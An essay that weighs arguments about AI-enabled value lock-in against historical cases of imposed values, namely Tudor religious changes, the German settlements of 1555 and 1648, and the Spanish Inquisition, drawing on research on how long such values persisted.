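# Do Values Imposed by a Single Powerful Ruler Last? Historical Cases and the Argument about AI Lock-in

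## The question and its place in arguments about AI

Rulers, ruling parties and occupying armies have often tried to change what a whole population believes or how it lives. Tudor monarchs tried to change their subjects' religion in the sixteenth century, as Communist parties did in the twentieth. Such an attempt, called a value imposition here, works through law, force or schooling, and historians have long asked how much of its effect remains once the pressure stops. More recently, some writers on artificial intelligence have argued that AI could let a single actor fix its values for millions of years. A natural reply is that rulers have tried to impose values before and the results have not lasted.

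Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) give the most detailed version of the argument in *AGI and Lock-in*. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that, with AGI, an institution could store a detailed specification of almost any set of values without losing information, and staff itself with AI systems that pursue those values faithfully until something outside stops them. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could last for at least millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

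Many failures count against this. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers the general objection that civilisation has always been in flux, so there is no reason to expect the flux to stop. He answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but always ends up in one slot.

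The analogy shows only that past movement is compatible with future rest. It gives no reason to think that the ball is about to drop. To support that further claim, MacAskill argues that people who wanted to control the future have failed because they die, cannot precisely determine what the next generation will value, and cannot build institutions that reliably represent their goals after their death. He argues that new technology could remove all of these limits.

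The economist Robin Hanson disputes the proposed causes of lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future*. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. People also change their values within one lifetime, and software decays even though it does not age. If Hanson is right, abolishing death would not stop values from changing, because death was never the main cause of change. He also doubts that any one power would get far enough ahead of the rest to impose its will everywhere.

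It would help to know why particular imposed values lasted or failed, and whether the same causes would still affect an undying ruler with loyal machines. Counting past failures does little to settle this disagreement.

### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in as a change after which all powerful actors hold values from a much narrower range than powerful actors might have adopted before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values outside that range. Permanent lock-in lasts until the civilisation ends, but they also apply the term to anything that lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how good the long-run future is.

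This definition describes a narrowing of the range, so a society could keep changing a good deal within that range and still count as locked in. The definition also refers to the values of powerful actors, so a population's private disagreement with its rulers does not prevent lock-in unless that disagreement can at some point reach the people who hold power.

An older definition, from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, is that a feature of civilisation is locked in when it is almost impossible to change. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill says the emphasis on impossibility is unhelpful because it would leave out a ruling group that could change course at any time but never does, which he regards as one of the central cases. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that the newer definition has a drawback too, since it puts a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions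 in the same class as a society that has reflected for a long time and is unlikely to change its views.

No historical case comes near this standard. China's imperial examinations are among the longest-lived institutions on record, and their core elements lasted more than two thousand years, about 0.2 per cent of a million years. History therefore contains no example of value lock-in, but it does contain shorter episodes that show what prolonged an imposition and what ended it.

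*AGI and Lock-in* also makes a claim about feasibility, and mostly does not estimate likelihood. It allows that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals its own founders could not later revise. The paper presents its arguments about storing values and defending a dominant institution as solid. It presents with less confidence the claim that AI systems would keep the intended values while learning about the world, since it has no argument that rules out every source of drift. Its most confident claim is that a civilisation on Earth could remain stable for millions of years, because it could do so by giving up growth and new technology altogether.

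Past failures cannot refute a claim of that kind, because it is conditional on a technology that no past ruler had. They bear more directly on likelihood, about which MacAskill also makes a claim. He thinks it fairly likely that somebody will try to exert extensive control over the future once that becomes possible, and he cites historical cases as evidence: Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France; the Tudor persecutions; Stalin's Great Terror; and the Khmer Rouge's abolition of religion in Cambodia. These cases are good evidence that rulers want to entrench their values, but mixed evidence that they can. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, but Mary I's restoration of Catholicism in England barely outlived her.

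### Four reasons why states have not lasted

*AGI and Lock-in* gives four reasons why the governments of sovereign states have been unstable, to explain why that instability need not continue.

The first is foreign intervention. Its most direct form is invasion, as when the Spanish and their native allies ended an Aztec empire about a century old. Outsiders can also unsettle a state just by being visible to people inside it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Communist party members in the Soviet Union lost faith in their system because people in non-totalitarian countries were obviously richer and happier.

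Ageing and death are the next source of change. A ruler who dies hands power to someone who may see things differently, and in democracies generational turnover has a similar effect. It is uncertain how much this matters. Caplan holds that succession, the transfer of power to the next ruler, was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. Anders Sandberg, who studied how long dictators stay in office, calculated that the average one would rule only about four years longer if nobody aged. Both may be right. Most dictators lose power before they reach old age, but in a party state that has already suppressed its rivals, the leader's death may be the main remaining chance for change.

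New technologies and new forms of social organisation can also favour new values. Agriculture brought larger groups together and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. The last source is internal rebellion, which takes two forms. In one, the army or security forces join a coup or stand aside. In the other, the rebels win even though the state's supporters resist them throughout.

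Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AI could weaken or remove each of the four. Their list, which they do not present as exhaustive, concerns governments and does not include a population that obeys in public but teaches its children something else at home. MacAskill comes closer when he says that rulers cannot determine the next generation's values, but he treats this as a technical limit that better technology could overcome. He does not ask how well rulers have overcome it with the older methods of school, church and police.

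### Regime, institution and private belief

An imposition can "last" in at least three senses. The regime that imposed the values, whether a person, dynasty or party, may survive. The institutions it set up, such as a law, church, school system or constitution, may survive. Or people may still hold the beliefs. Any of these can persist after the others have gone.

In Caplan's account of the Soviet Union, belief failed within the party while it still governed. In Germany, the effects of Nazi propaganda outlasted the regime, which ended in 1945. They were still detectable half a century later in the opinions of people who had been children under it. The United States Constitution has outlived every government formed under it, and MacAskill suggests that it preserved its founders' liberal values, in a modified but recognisable form, for more than 250 years. He considers the persistence of values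 much more important than the persistence of any individual or regime.

Private belief is the hardest of the three to observe, because punishment gives people a reason to hide it. While the state punishes dissent, outward compliance (obeying in public while privately believing something else) looks the same as conversion. For example, church attendance is weak evidence of faith in a country that fines absentees, and becomes better evidence after the fines end.

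Attempts to impose values can fail through reversal or backlash, which have different causes. A reversal can happen because the ruler changes. Mary I had Protestants burned and ordered everyone to Catholic Mass, and a few years later her successor, Elizabeth I, outlawed the Mass. That reversal by itself is not evidence of what the English had come to believe under Mary. In a backlash, people hold a forbidden belief or identity more strongly because somebody tried to suppress it. The difference matters for the argument about AI because a ruler who never died would have no successor to reverse the policy but could still provoke a backlash.

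East Germany shows that a regime's values can persist after its institutions have gone. After 1990 the new government completely replaced the Communist system with the West German one. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005) controlled for economic incentives and still found that East Germans favoured redistribution and state intervention more than West Germans did. The gap was especially large among older people, who had lived under Communism for longer. Econlib (2005) observed that one might have expected the opposite, with people who had suffered under Communism rejecting whatever reminded them of it.

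Some of that gap may predate the regime. Voth (2020), in *Persistence*, points to evidence that before 1945 the area that became East Germany already had lower church attendance, more working women and more Communist voters than the west. The larger effect among older people is consistent with Communist rule having had an influence, but it isn't enough to determine how much of the average difference Communism created and how much it preserved.

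Observers can easily mistake a further outcome, persistence, for backlash. When a ban ends and the forbidden practice reappears, the belief may have survived at its old strength because parents quietly passed it to their children. Evidence of backlash therefore has to show that people who felt the pressure hold the belief more strongly than similar people who did not.

### How researchers measure what lasted

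Studies of persistence typically measure something in the past and relate it to a later outcome, often in the present. A correlation between the two does not establish that a ruler caused the outcome. Effective Thesis' *Historical Persistence and Contingency* distinguishes persistence, which is how long a feature lasts, from contingency, which is how much of it is attributable to a particular agent's decision at a particular time. For example, a country that lost its religion under an atheist party might have lost much of it anyway. Researchers therefore look for a comparison group that resembles the affected population in every way except that the values were not imposed on it.

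One way to find such a group is a cohort comparison, which compares people born in different years to see how exposure in youth affected them. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, used German social surveys from 1996 and 2006, with about 5,300 respondents of German descent in 264 towns and cities. They counted respondents as committed anti-Semites only if they answered 6 or 7, on a scale of hostility from 1 to 7, to each of three questions: whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they share the blame for their own persecution, and whether they exploit their status as victims. About 10 per cent of respondents born in the 1930s met that test, compared with 3.6 per cent of all other respondents.

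Germans born in the 1930s are more anti-Semitic than both older and younger Germans. They were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, so their early schooling fell under the Nazis. Germans born later are in general less anti-Semitic, which could explain why the 1930s group differs from younger people but not why it differs from older ones. However, the method misses people who died before they could be surveyed. Men born in the 1920s show no excess of extreme views, and Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to the war, because many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, which had particularly high casualties.

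The other common method is to compare people on either side of a border that no longer exists. The frontier of the Habsburg Empire once ran through what are now single countries in Eastern Europe, and communities on both sides of it have shared the same formal institutions for about a century. In *The Empire Is Dead, Long Live the Empire!*, Becker, Boeckh and colleagues (2011) compared people living in a narrow band around the old border. Those on the formerly Habsburg side trusted the courts and the police more and met less corruption in them. Using a narrow band reduces the risk of comparing two regions that always differed, which is the difficulty with East and West Germany. Becker and colleagues also repeated the analysis with invented borders, shifted away from the real one, to check that the differences were due to the real border and not to a gradual change across the region. The study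 is a better example of the method than of imposed values, since they attribute the trust to a well-respected local administration and not to a campaign to change what people thought.

Economists still argue over how many such correlations are spurious. Even a sound correlation is measured at a single moment, and can miss a belief that is dormant at the time. Voth describes research on Austrian towns that had suffered in the Ottoman advances on Vienna in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. For most of the twentieth century these towns leaned no further right than others, so a survey in 1990 would have found no difference. They began to lean further right after the far-right Freedom Party started campaigning against Turkish membership of the European Union in 2005.

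Results for one kind of belief do not carry over to another, either. In *Sticky Traditions*, a review of economists' work on culture, Giuliano (2026) concludes that norms tend to last remarkably long but change at very different speeds. Norms rooted in deep historical values resist change most, while attitudes to redistribution adapt more quickly. This makes the East German result a little surprising, because the attitude involved should have been among the easier ones to shift back.

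There are no opinion surveys from the sixteenth century. The evidence for the older cases is mostly conduct, such as who attended which church and whom the courts punished, and enforcement distorts this kind of evidence.

### Which cases to compare

The relevant cases range from the Reformation to the constitutions that modern occupying armies wrote for defeated countries. Each meets three conditions: one identifiable actor, whether a monarch, a party or an army, was responsible; that actor declared that it aimed to change belief or conduct; and the outcome can be observed, either after enforcement ended or across at least one change of ruler.

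The first two conditions exclude many of the cases covered by research on persistence. Societies that once farmed with the plough still have fewer women in paid work, according to research that Giuliano reviews, but no ruler introduced the plough to keep women at home. Attitudes to homosexuality, smoking and sex before marriage have changed greatly in about forty years, also without any one person or group directing the change. Such changes support the suspicion that central power has seldom been the main influence on values, but they don't show what happens when a central power makes a determined attempt to impose them.

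The third condition excludes cases where the founder still rules and still punishes dissent, because nobody can observe what people would do if the punishment stopped. Yet such a regime, while it lasts, is the closest historical parallel to lock-in. Including cases where power has changed hands but enforcement continues, as in Iran or China, recovers some of this evidence, though people's private beliefs are still hard to determine.

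There is no complete list of attempts to impose values, so we can't take a random sample, and the attempts that people remember are probably not typical. Historians are drawn to dramatic campaigns that left large archives. An imposition that succeeded completely may now look like ordinary tradition to the descendants of the people who suffered it, in which case it seldom enters the literature on coercion. Extermination also hides cases, since there are no Cathar families left to survey. Nor are the cases independent, because Elizabeth was undoing Mary's settlement and later Communist parties knew the Soviet example.

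For these reasons, the share of known cases that failed cannot tell us how likely the next attempt is to fail. This is especially true of an attempt by a hegemon, an actor with military and economic dominance over all others, because no ruler in the comparison was one. The cases can still support more modest inferences. One well-documented success is enough to refute the claim that imposed values never last. Where two impositions began in similar ways and ended differently, comparing them gives some indication of which conditions mattered.

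## Official religion in Reformation England and Germany

The Crown changed England's official religion four times between 1534 and 1559, by the count of the Catholic magazine America. In the same decades, the rulers of the several hundred states in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation centred on what is now Germany, were each deciding whether to follow Martin Luther out of the Catholic Church. The first three English settlements ended soon after the monarchs who ordered them died, while many of the German rulers' choices are still reflected in where Germany's Protestant and Catholic churches predominate.

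### Four monarchs

Henry VIII reigned from 1509 to 1547 but broke with Rome only in 1534, after the pope had refused to annul his first marriage. Parliament declared him head of the Church in England and made it treason to deny the title. He closed the monasteries, sold much of their land and ordered every parish to buy an English Bible. But he kept Catholic theology, as a 2010 New York Review of Books essay on two histories of the period noted, and the Mass stayed in Latin. In 1536 the north rebelled in defence of the old ways and was defeated. Henry punished dissent on both sides. On one day in July 1540, he had three men executed as traitors for loyalty to the pope and three more burned as Protestant heretics. The number of people executed for their religion during his reign depends on whether refusing to accept the king's title counts as a religious offence or as treason, but excluding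 the rebels it was probably several dozen on each side.

His son Edward VI became king at nine and died six and a half years later. The men who governed for him took religious reform much further than Henry had. They replaced the Latin Mass with an English prayer book in 1549 and a more plainly Protestant one in 1552, told parishes to remove their images and altars, and abolished the endowments that paid for prayers for the dead. Royal commissioners toured the country to check that parishes obeyed, and most did. Devon and Cornwall rebelled against the prayer book in 1549, and royal troops killed thousands of people there. Edward's government burned only two people for heresy, both radicals whom most Protestants also condemned.

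Mary I, Henry's Catholic elder daughter, reigned from July 1553 to November 1558. She had Edward's religious laws repealed within months and brought England back under the pope about a year later. Parishes had to put back the altars, vestments and crucifixes they had recently sold, smashed or hidden, and mostly did so at their own expense. Mary could not recover most of the monastic land, because its new owners sat in Parliament and would not give it up. From 1555 the authorities burned 284 Protestants in under four years. The Independent's *Fires of Faith, By Eamon Duffy* breaks the figure down into 228 men and 56 women.

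Elizabeth I reigned for more than 44 years, until 1603, and undid Mary's settlement in 1559. Her first Parliament ended papal authority again, restored an English prayer book and set a fine of 12 pence for missing church on Sunday. Almost all of Mary's bishops refused to swear to Elizabeth's supremacy over the church and lost their posts, while most parish priests conformed and kept theirs. In 1569 two northern earls led the last large Catholic revolt, and the pope excommunicated Elizabeth the next year. From 1581 the fine for missing church could reach £20 a month, and from 1585 a priest ordained abroad could be executed just for being in England.

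Times Higher Education's *Book of the week* puts the number of Catholics whom Elizabeth executed at more than 200. That is not far below Mary's total, but Elizabeth's executions averaged about five a year, while Mary's averaged six a month once the burnings had begun. According to The New York Review of Books, Elizabeth wanted political conformity, whereas Mary wanted theological conformity as well. For much of Elizabeth's reign, Catholics who came to church and kept quiet could expect to be left alone, so the law rewarded outward compliance, with little inquiry into belief.

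Christopher Trychay was the priest of Morebath, a small parish in Devon, from 1520 to 1574. He said the Latin Mass, gave it up, took it up again and gave it up for good. Many other clergy did the same. Careers like this are good evidence that the Crown could detect and punish disobedience across the country year after year, but they are poor evidence of belief, as is church attendance under threat of a fine.

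### Did Mary's early death decide the outcome?

An older generation of historians thought Mary's attempt to restore Catholicism was bound to fail. A. F. Pollard, the leading Tudor historian between the world wars, treated the Reformation as inevitable, according to the Washington Examiner's *Good Queen Mary*. On that view, the restoration would have failed even if Mary had lived longer.

The Cambridge historian Eamon Duffy disagrees. He had argued in earlier work that the Crown imposed Protestantism on a reluctant population. In *Fires of Faith*, his book on Mary's reign, he argues that the country was still mostly Catholic in sympathy when she took the throne and more firmly Catholic when she died. He credits Cardinal Reginald Pole, her archbishop of Canterbury, with a practical programme of reform. In his account, the programme was stopped only by bad luck, when Mary died of cancer at 42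 and Pole died on the same day.

Duffy's best evidence is that under Pole, clergy became committed enough to give up their livings in 1559 rather than serve a Protestant church. This resistance was much more widespread than any that Edward's clergy had offered Mary, but it was strongest at the top. The bishops left, while most parish priests, the clergy ordinary villagers heard, stayed.

Mary's accession may also be weaker evidence of Catholic feeling than it looks. When Edward died, his council proclaimed his Protestant cousin Lady Jane Grey queen, but her support collapsed in under a fortnight, once Mary had raised an army in East Anglia. The New York Review of Books suggests that Mary's following there owed at least as much to the social and economic weight of her household as to her religion. Londoners deserted Jane too, though many of them were Protestant. People may simply have preferred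 Mary because she was Henry VIII's daughter and Jane was only his great-niece.

Mary faced other obstacles besides a short reign. Twenty years of upheaval had broken the clergy's wealth and standing and damaged the universities that trained them. The sale of monastic land had given thousands of families a stake in the break with Rome. Her marriage to Philip II of Spain drew England into a war that lost Calais, its last possession in France. Eric Ives, the biographer of Jane Grey, calls Mary's rule arguably the most inglorious in English history. Most of these troubles might have faded in a longer reign, so they don't show that the Catholic restoration had to fail.

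The harder problem for Duffy's argument is that Mary had no child, so her successor under an act of 1544 was Elizabeth. If Mary had lived to 55, as her father did, she would have died in 1571, when Elizabeth was 37 and could still have expected a long reign. Another thirteen years of Catholic schooling and preaching would have made a second reversal more difficult, but not obviously impossible, since Mary herself had taken England back to Rome after twenty years outside it. A long reign would have helped her most if she had also produced a Catholic heir.

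Elizabeth had both advantages, a long reign and a friendly heir. By the time she died, anyone who had been fifteen at her accession was about sixty, so hardly anyone still alive had lived in Catholic England as an adult. Her successor, James I, was a Protestant and left her church in place. Because she had both advantages, we can't tell from the English case which mattered more. Chance also played a part, since Elizabeth nearly died of smallpox in 1562, when one of the strongest claimants to her throne was the Catholic Mary, Queen of Scots.

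Duffy is therefore probably right that English Catholicism was viable in 1558, and Pollard's claim of inevitability is hard to defend. The stronger claim, that a few more years of Mary's rule would have been enough to secure it, has much less support. Edward's death at fifteen similarly cut short the imposition of Protestantism, and nobody can say what he would have achieved had he lived to fifty.

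### The rule of 1555

The Holy Roman Emperor Charles V, a devout Catholic, tried to impose a single faith on the whole Empire. In 1547 he defeated an alliance of Protestant princes and ordered their churches to accept a compromise creed. Within five years his position had weakened so much that he had to concede their right to worship as they chose. His brother Ferdinand and the princes reached a religious settlement at Augsburg in 1555.

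In *The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, which German History in Documents and Images provides in English, the emperor and the princes promised not to make war on one another over religion. In practice, this left each ruler free to set the faith of his own territory. Lawyers later summed this up as *cuius regio, eius religio* ("whose realm, his religion"). Subjects who could not accept their ruler's choice were allowed to sell their property and leave. The peace covered only Catholics and Lutherans, so it did not protect Calvinists (also called Reformed Protestants). A bishop who turned Protestant had to give up his office and the lands that went with it. Towns that answered directly to the emperor and already had both faiths were to keep both.

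Scholars disagree about how far the princes imposed Protestantism on their subjects. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2014), in *Elite Influence?*, cite an estimate that only about a tenth of the population took a lasting interest in the ideas of the Reformation, while as much as 80 per cent belonged to a Protestant church by the end of the century. If those figures are right, most conversions were involuntary. Cantoni (2011), in *Adopting a New Religion*, thinks that large parts of the population accepted Luther's teaching willingly and that the princes were more cautious. Towns often hired Protestant preachers long before their lords approved.

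Both accounts could be true of different places. But when a ruler and a town disagreed, the ruler usually won. Cantoni finds that by about 1600 few cities differed in religion from their territory's lord, and the main exceptions were in Upper Austria, Silesia and the duchies around Jülich and Kleve on the lower Rhine. First Things' *Confessionalism and State-building* describes how towns, nobles and monasteries used their old legal privileges to resist the princes' efforts to impose a uniform faith.

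Under the rule of 1555, a territory's official religion could change with each new ruler, as it could in England. The Palatinate, a large principality on the Rhine, became Lutheran in 1556 and Calvinist under the next elector. It became Lutheran again in 1576 and Calvinist again in 1583, each time because a new man had taken charge.

### Which princes converted

In a 2012 study in the *Economic Journal*, Cantoni tried to explain why some rulers converted to Protestantism and others didn't. He collected data on 119 territories, including 43 self-governing imperial cities. By 1600, 68 per cent of the territories were Protestant. He estimated how much various features of a territory changed its chance of being Protestant by that date.

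Territories under a bishop or abbot were about 50 percentage points less likely to turn Protestant than otherwise similar ones. The rule that a bishop who converted lost his lands must have helped to keep them Catholic. Larger territories and those further from Wittenberg, the Saxon town where Luther taught, were also more likely to stay Catholic. Other things being equal, an extra 150 kilometres from Wittenberg lowered the chance of conversion by about 11 percentage points. The ruler's age made no measurable difference, although historians have often supposed that younger princes found it easier to break with Rome.

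Cantoni argues that distance from Wittenberg mattered because converting was riskier farther away. Until 1555 a prince who converted risked an attack by the emperor, and the risk was smaller if a strong neighbour had already converted. Saxony, which included Wittenberg, was the first large state to commit itself. Slow news is a less likely explanation, because Cantoni shows that news of Luther spread quickly. Augsburg, 410 kilometres from Wittenberg, had printed 201 editions of Luther's works by 1526, ten more than Wittenberg itself, and Protestant preachers appeared in distant cities as early as in near ones.

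To test this, he divided the century into five periods and followed 74 territories through them, leaving out the imperial cities. A territory was more likely to turn Protestant if its neighbours had done so in the previous period. In the simplest version of the model, a rise of 20 percentage points in the weighted share of Protestant neighbours raised the chance of conversion by roughly 15 percentage points. The effect was largest in the 1530s, when the law gave the least protection, and weaker for big territories, which could defend themselves. Neighbours' later conversions did not predict a ruler's choice, which counts against a shared regional trend driving them all.

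The study's estimates for single periods are imprecise, and it does not measure what any prince believed. But it suggests that the faith of a German village in 1600 depended a good deal on its lord's military position, and less on what its people had wanted in 1517. That makes the princes' choices useful for studying the later effects of an imposed religion.

### The map of 1624 and the vote of 1932

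The Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648 began partly as a fight over the Augsburg rule, and conquest moved many territories from one faith to the other. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the war, required church property and public worship to return to whatever they had been on 1 January 1624, according to the text in German History in Documents and Images. Subjects of the other recognised faith who had no right of worship in that year could still pray at home, attend services across the border and send their children to schools of their own faith. Guilds and hospitals could not turn them away. The treaty also extended protection to Calvinists.

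A prince could still convert, but he could no longer require his subjects to convert with him. Another clause, however, still let a lord order dissenters to emigrate, provided they could sell their property.

Most areas kept a single faith for the next three hundred years. People seldom moved, and Catholics and Protestants rarely intermarried. The law that had fixed the religious map lapsed when the Empire ended in 1806, but the map changed little until the mass migrations around the Second World War. Outward compliance cannot explain this persistence, because for most of the nineteenth century nobody was punishing Saxons who became Catholic.

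Spenkuch and Tillmann used the map to study how religion affected support for the Nazis. Protestant areas voted for Hitler much more heavily than Catholic ones, but they also differed in jobs, wealth and location, any of which might have been the cause. Spenkuch and Tillmann therefore used only the part of each county's religious make-up that they could predict from its ruler's faith around 1624. Within the same electoral district, the Catholic share of the population was almost 43 percentage points higher in counties where that ruler had been Catholic. From this difference and data on 982 counties in the November 1932 election, they estimated that Catholics were about 28 percentage points less likely than Protestants to vote Nazi. About 26 per cent of eligible voters chose the party in that election.

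The method assumes that a prince's choice in the sixteenth century affected the 1932 vote only through religion. Nobody can test this directly, and a Protestant ruler might also have left behind different schools or a different attitude to the state. Spenkuch and Tillmann calculated that such a side effect would have to be around 12.5 percentage points, almost half the Nazi vote, to overturn their result. An effect that big seems unlikely, though smaller ones would still shrink their estimate.

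The journal version of the study appeared in print in 2018, with somewhat different figures. Spencer (2020), in *Article Note*, reports that religion alone accounted for about 58 per cent of the variation in the Nazi vote across counties. Protestants outnumbered Catholics by eight to one among Nazi voters, compared with two to one in the population.

Catholics' resistance to the Nazis seems to have depended on the position their clergy took at the time, rather than on values princes had imposed ten generations earlier. From 1930 the German bishops warned Catholics against the Nazi party, and some forbade them to join it and refused the sacraments to those who did. A few priests defied their bishops and supported Hitler openly. Spenkuch and Tillmann (2017), in *Who voted (and didn't) for Hitler, and why?*, located 138 of these priests and found that the gap between Catholic and Protestant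 voting was 32 to 41 per cent smaller in communities within ten miles of them. They also found that ordinary Catholics' resistance collapsed when the bishops dropped their opposition in the spring of 1933.

The princes had therefore handed down membership of a church and some willingness to follow its clergy. Whoever led the church at the time supplied the political content, which could change in a few weeks. The clergy's influence also had limits, since Catholics were as likely as Protestants to vote Communist despite years of warnings from the pulpit. Becker and Voth (2022) explain the Nazi vote differently in *From the Death of God to the Rise of Hitler*, arguing that the Nazis did best wherever Christianity had only shallow roots. Spenkuch and Tillmann had found that the gap between Catholic and Protestant support for the Nazis remained after they allowed for church attendance, so depth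 of faith is unlikely to explain all of it. The two explanations are compatible, and neither requires the beliefs of 1624 to have survived intact.

### When the heir converted

Princes continued to change their religion, and two conversions, one before the treaty of 1648 and one after, show how much the treaty had to do with keeping each territory's religion the same. In December 1613 John Sigismund, the elector of Lutheran Brandenburg, publicly took communion in the Calvinist manner, hoping his subjects would follow. The Lutheran clergy preached against him, his wife refused to convert, and in 1615 a crowd rioted in Berlin after his officials had stripped the cathedral of its images. The nobles and towns, whose consent he needed for taxes, demanded guarantees. He gave way that year and promised that his subjects could remain Lutheran. His descendants ruled as Calvinists over a mostly Lutheran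 population for the next two centuries.

Organised resistance and their ruler's shortage of money protected the Brandenburgers, who did not yet have the treaty of 1648 to rely on. It also helped that the peace of 1555 did not recognise Calvinism. By 1613 Lutheranism had also been the territory's religion for more than seventy years. The Palatinate's electors had succeeded in replacing Lutheranism with Calvinism half a century earlier, when the Lutheran church there was only a few years old.

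In 1697 the elector of Saxony, Augustus the Strong, became a Catholic so that he could be elected king of Poland. Under the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, he could have tried to return Luther's own country to Catholicism. But the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 legally guaranteed that Saxony's churches, schools and church property would stay Lutheran, because they had been Lutheran in 1624. Augustus assured his subjects at once that nothing would change. His son also converted, and the dynasty remained Catholic until the monarchy fell in 1918, when the population was still overwhelmingly Lutheran.

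The Brandenburg case gives reason to doubt that the treaty alone kept Saxony Lutheran. Saxony's nobles and towns could also have resisted a change, and Augustus wanted their taxes for Poland. But the treaty meant that they did not have to win the argument again with every new elector. It also gave outsiders a reason to intervene, because Sweden and France had signed it and the other Protestant princes watched for breaches.

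That protection did not cover everyone. The Habsburg emperors were strong enough to keep most of their hereditary lands outside the 1624 rule, and they went on making those lands Catholic. In 1731 the archbishop of Salzburg ordered some 20,000 Protestants to leave. They had kept their faith in secret for generations, but their families had no right of worship in 1624, and the emigration clause gave the archbishop a pretext to expel them.

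England also came to prevent a new monarch, by law, from changing the official religion as Mary I had done when she took the country back to Rome in about sixteen months. James II, a Catholic, inherited the throne in 1685, began to promote Catholics to public office, and lost his crown within four years. In 1689 Parliament barred Catholics from the succession. German law had let an heir choose his own faith but not change the country's churches, whereas English law kept the monarch as head of the Church and required him to be a Protestant.

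## Religious policing in Spain and Japan

In Tudor England, an official religion usually lasted about as long as the monarch who imposed it. Spain and Japan each built a permanent organisation to find followers of a forbidden faith. The Spanish Inquisition operated from 1478 to 1834, and Japan banned Christianity from 1614 to 1873. No later ruler reversed either policy for more than two centuries, so these cases are better evidence than England's of how steady enforcement can affect belief.

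### How the Inquisition worked

Pope Sixtus IV authorised the Inquisition in 1478 and gave the Spanish Crown control of it. Its first targets were conversos, Catholics of Jewish origin whom it suspected of practising Judaism in secret. *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution* (Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth, 2021) describes how a case proceeded. Somebody secretly denounced a neighbour, relative or acquaintance. The prosecutor and then the tribunal reviewed the accusation, and if they thought it strong enough, officers arrested the suspect. The trial usually lasted several years, and the evidence came almost entirely from people who knew the accused. Inquisitors could use torture only in cases of major heresy, and in theory a confession under torture was invalid if the accused later withdrew it. The tribunal usually announced its sentences at a large public ceremony, the auto de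 fe. Penalties ranged from a mild reprimand to burning at the stake, which the civil authorities carried out.

The Inquisition had sixteen tribunals in what is now Spain, with three inquisitors each, so fewer than fifty judges policed the whole country at any one time. They relied on local church officials and on unpaid lay helpers, many of whom wanted only the prestige. Drelichman and colleagues collected 67,521 trial records and estimated that the Inquisition held about 136,000 trials in all, or about 380 a year. This amounts to about sixteen trials per modern municipality over three and a half centuries. According to a guide for inquisitors, a trial was mainly meant to serve the public good and "put fear into others".

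The Inquisition was more violent at the start than these averages suggest. Karlikowski's *Spanish Inquisition* collects historians' estimates of total executions, which range from under 3,000 to about 12,000, and most of them place the majority of the deaths before about 1530. Many more people confessed under Edicts of Grace, which let them avoid a formal trial if they came forward within a set period. At least 5,200 did so at Toledo between 1485 and 1487. For 1540 to 1700, the surviving annual reports list 44,674 trials and 826 people burned in person, a rate below 2 per cent. Later inquisitors probably needed so few executions because the early ones had frightened people and the public ceremonies kept reminding them.

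The Inquisition also spent much of its time on people who were not secret followers of another religion. More than a quarter of its trials were for "heretical propositions", which covered both theological writing and casual remarks that somebody thought blasphemous. In *Long-run effects of the Spanish Inquisition* (Vidal-Robert, 2014), trials for secret Judaism, Islam and Lutheranism together make up less than half the total. Vidal-Robert argues that the Crown also used the tribunals against political dissent. By the late eighteenth century the tribunals held far fewer trials, and many ended in acquittal.

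### Traces in Spanish towns

Drelichman and colleagues studied whether the parts of Spain where the Inquisition was most active still differ from the rest of the country. They matched about 58,000 Inquisition trials to modern municipalities. For each municipality, they divided the number of years with at least one trial by the number of years for which records survive. They preferred this measure to a count of trials because a single visible case could frighten a whole town. Just over half of Spain's roughly 8,100 municipalities scored zero, though some may have done so only because their records are lost.

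They then compared the scores with opinion surveys from 2000 to 2015, the 2011 census, and local income estimated from satellite measurements of light at night. Where persecution was heavier, people now attend church more, trust others less, have less education and earn less. An increase of one standard deviation in the intensity of persecution (0.058 on a scale from 0 to 1) is associated with 1.3 to 3.7 per cent more attendance at services, trust that is lower by 0.03 to 0.05 standard deviations, and about €330 less income per person each year.

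For education they report a much wider contrast, between no trials and trials in half of all years. This difference lowers the share of people with secondary or higher education by 2.7 percentage points, from an average of 47.5 per cent. A difference of one standard deviation would lower it by only about 0.3 points. They also estimate that Spain's national income would be 4.1 per cent higher if the Inquisition had never existed, but this assumes that persecution caused the whole gap, and they concede that they cannot strictly establish causation.

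There is some evidence against the alternative explanation that the inquisitors chose towns that were already poor and devout. The Inquisition funded itself from fines and confiscated property, so it had a reason to prefer rich places. In Castile, towns with a hospital in the early modern period, which suggests some wealth, had about five times the persecution of towns without one. Towns with heavy persecution had also produced fewer prominent religious figures before 1480. However, when Drelichman and colleagues controlled for early hospitals in a smaller Castilian sample, the link between persecution and church attendance, the one effect the Inquisition intended, fell by about half and became only weakly significant.

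The differences seem to go back to the Inquisition's time. Soon after its abolition, Spain had a series of civil wars in which the Carlists, an ultra-conservative Catholic movement, fought the ruling branch of the royal family. In Catalonia, Valencia and the Balearic Islands, the Carlists had more supporters and more local societies in places where persecution had been heavier. This makes it less likely that something in the twentieth century, such as Franco's dictatorship, produced the whole pattern.

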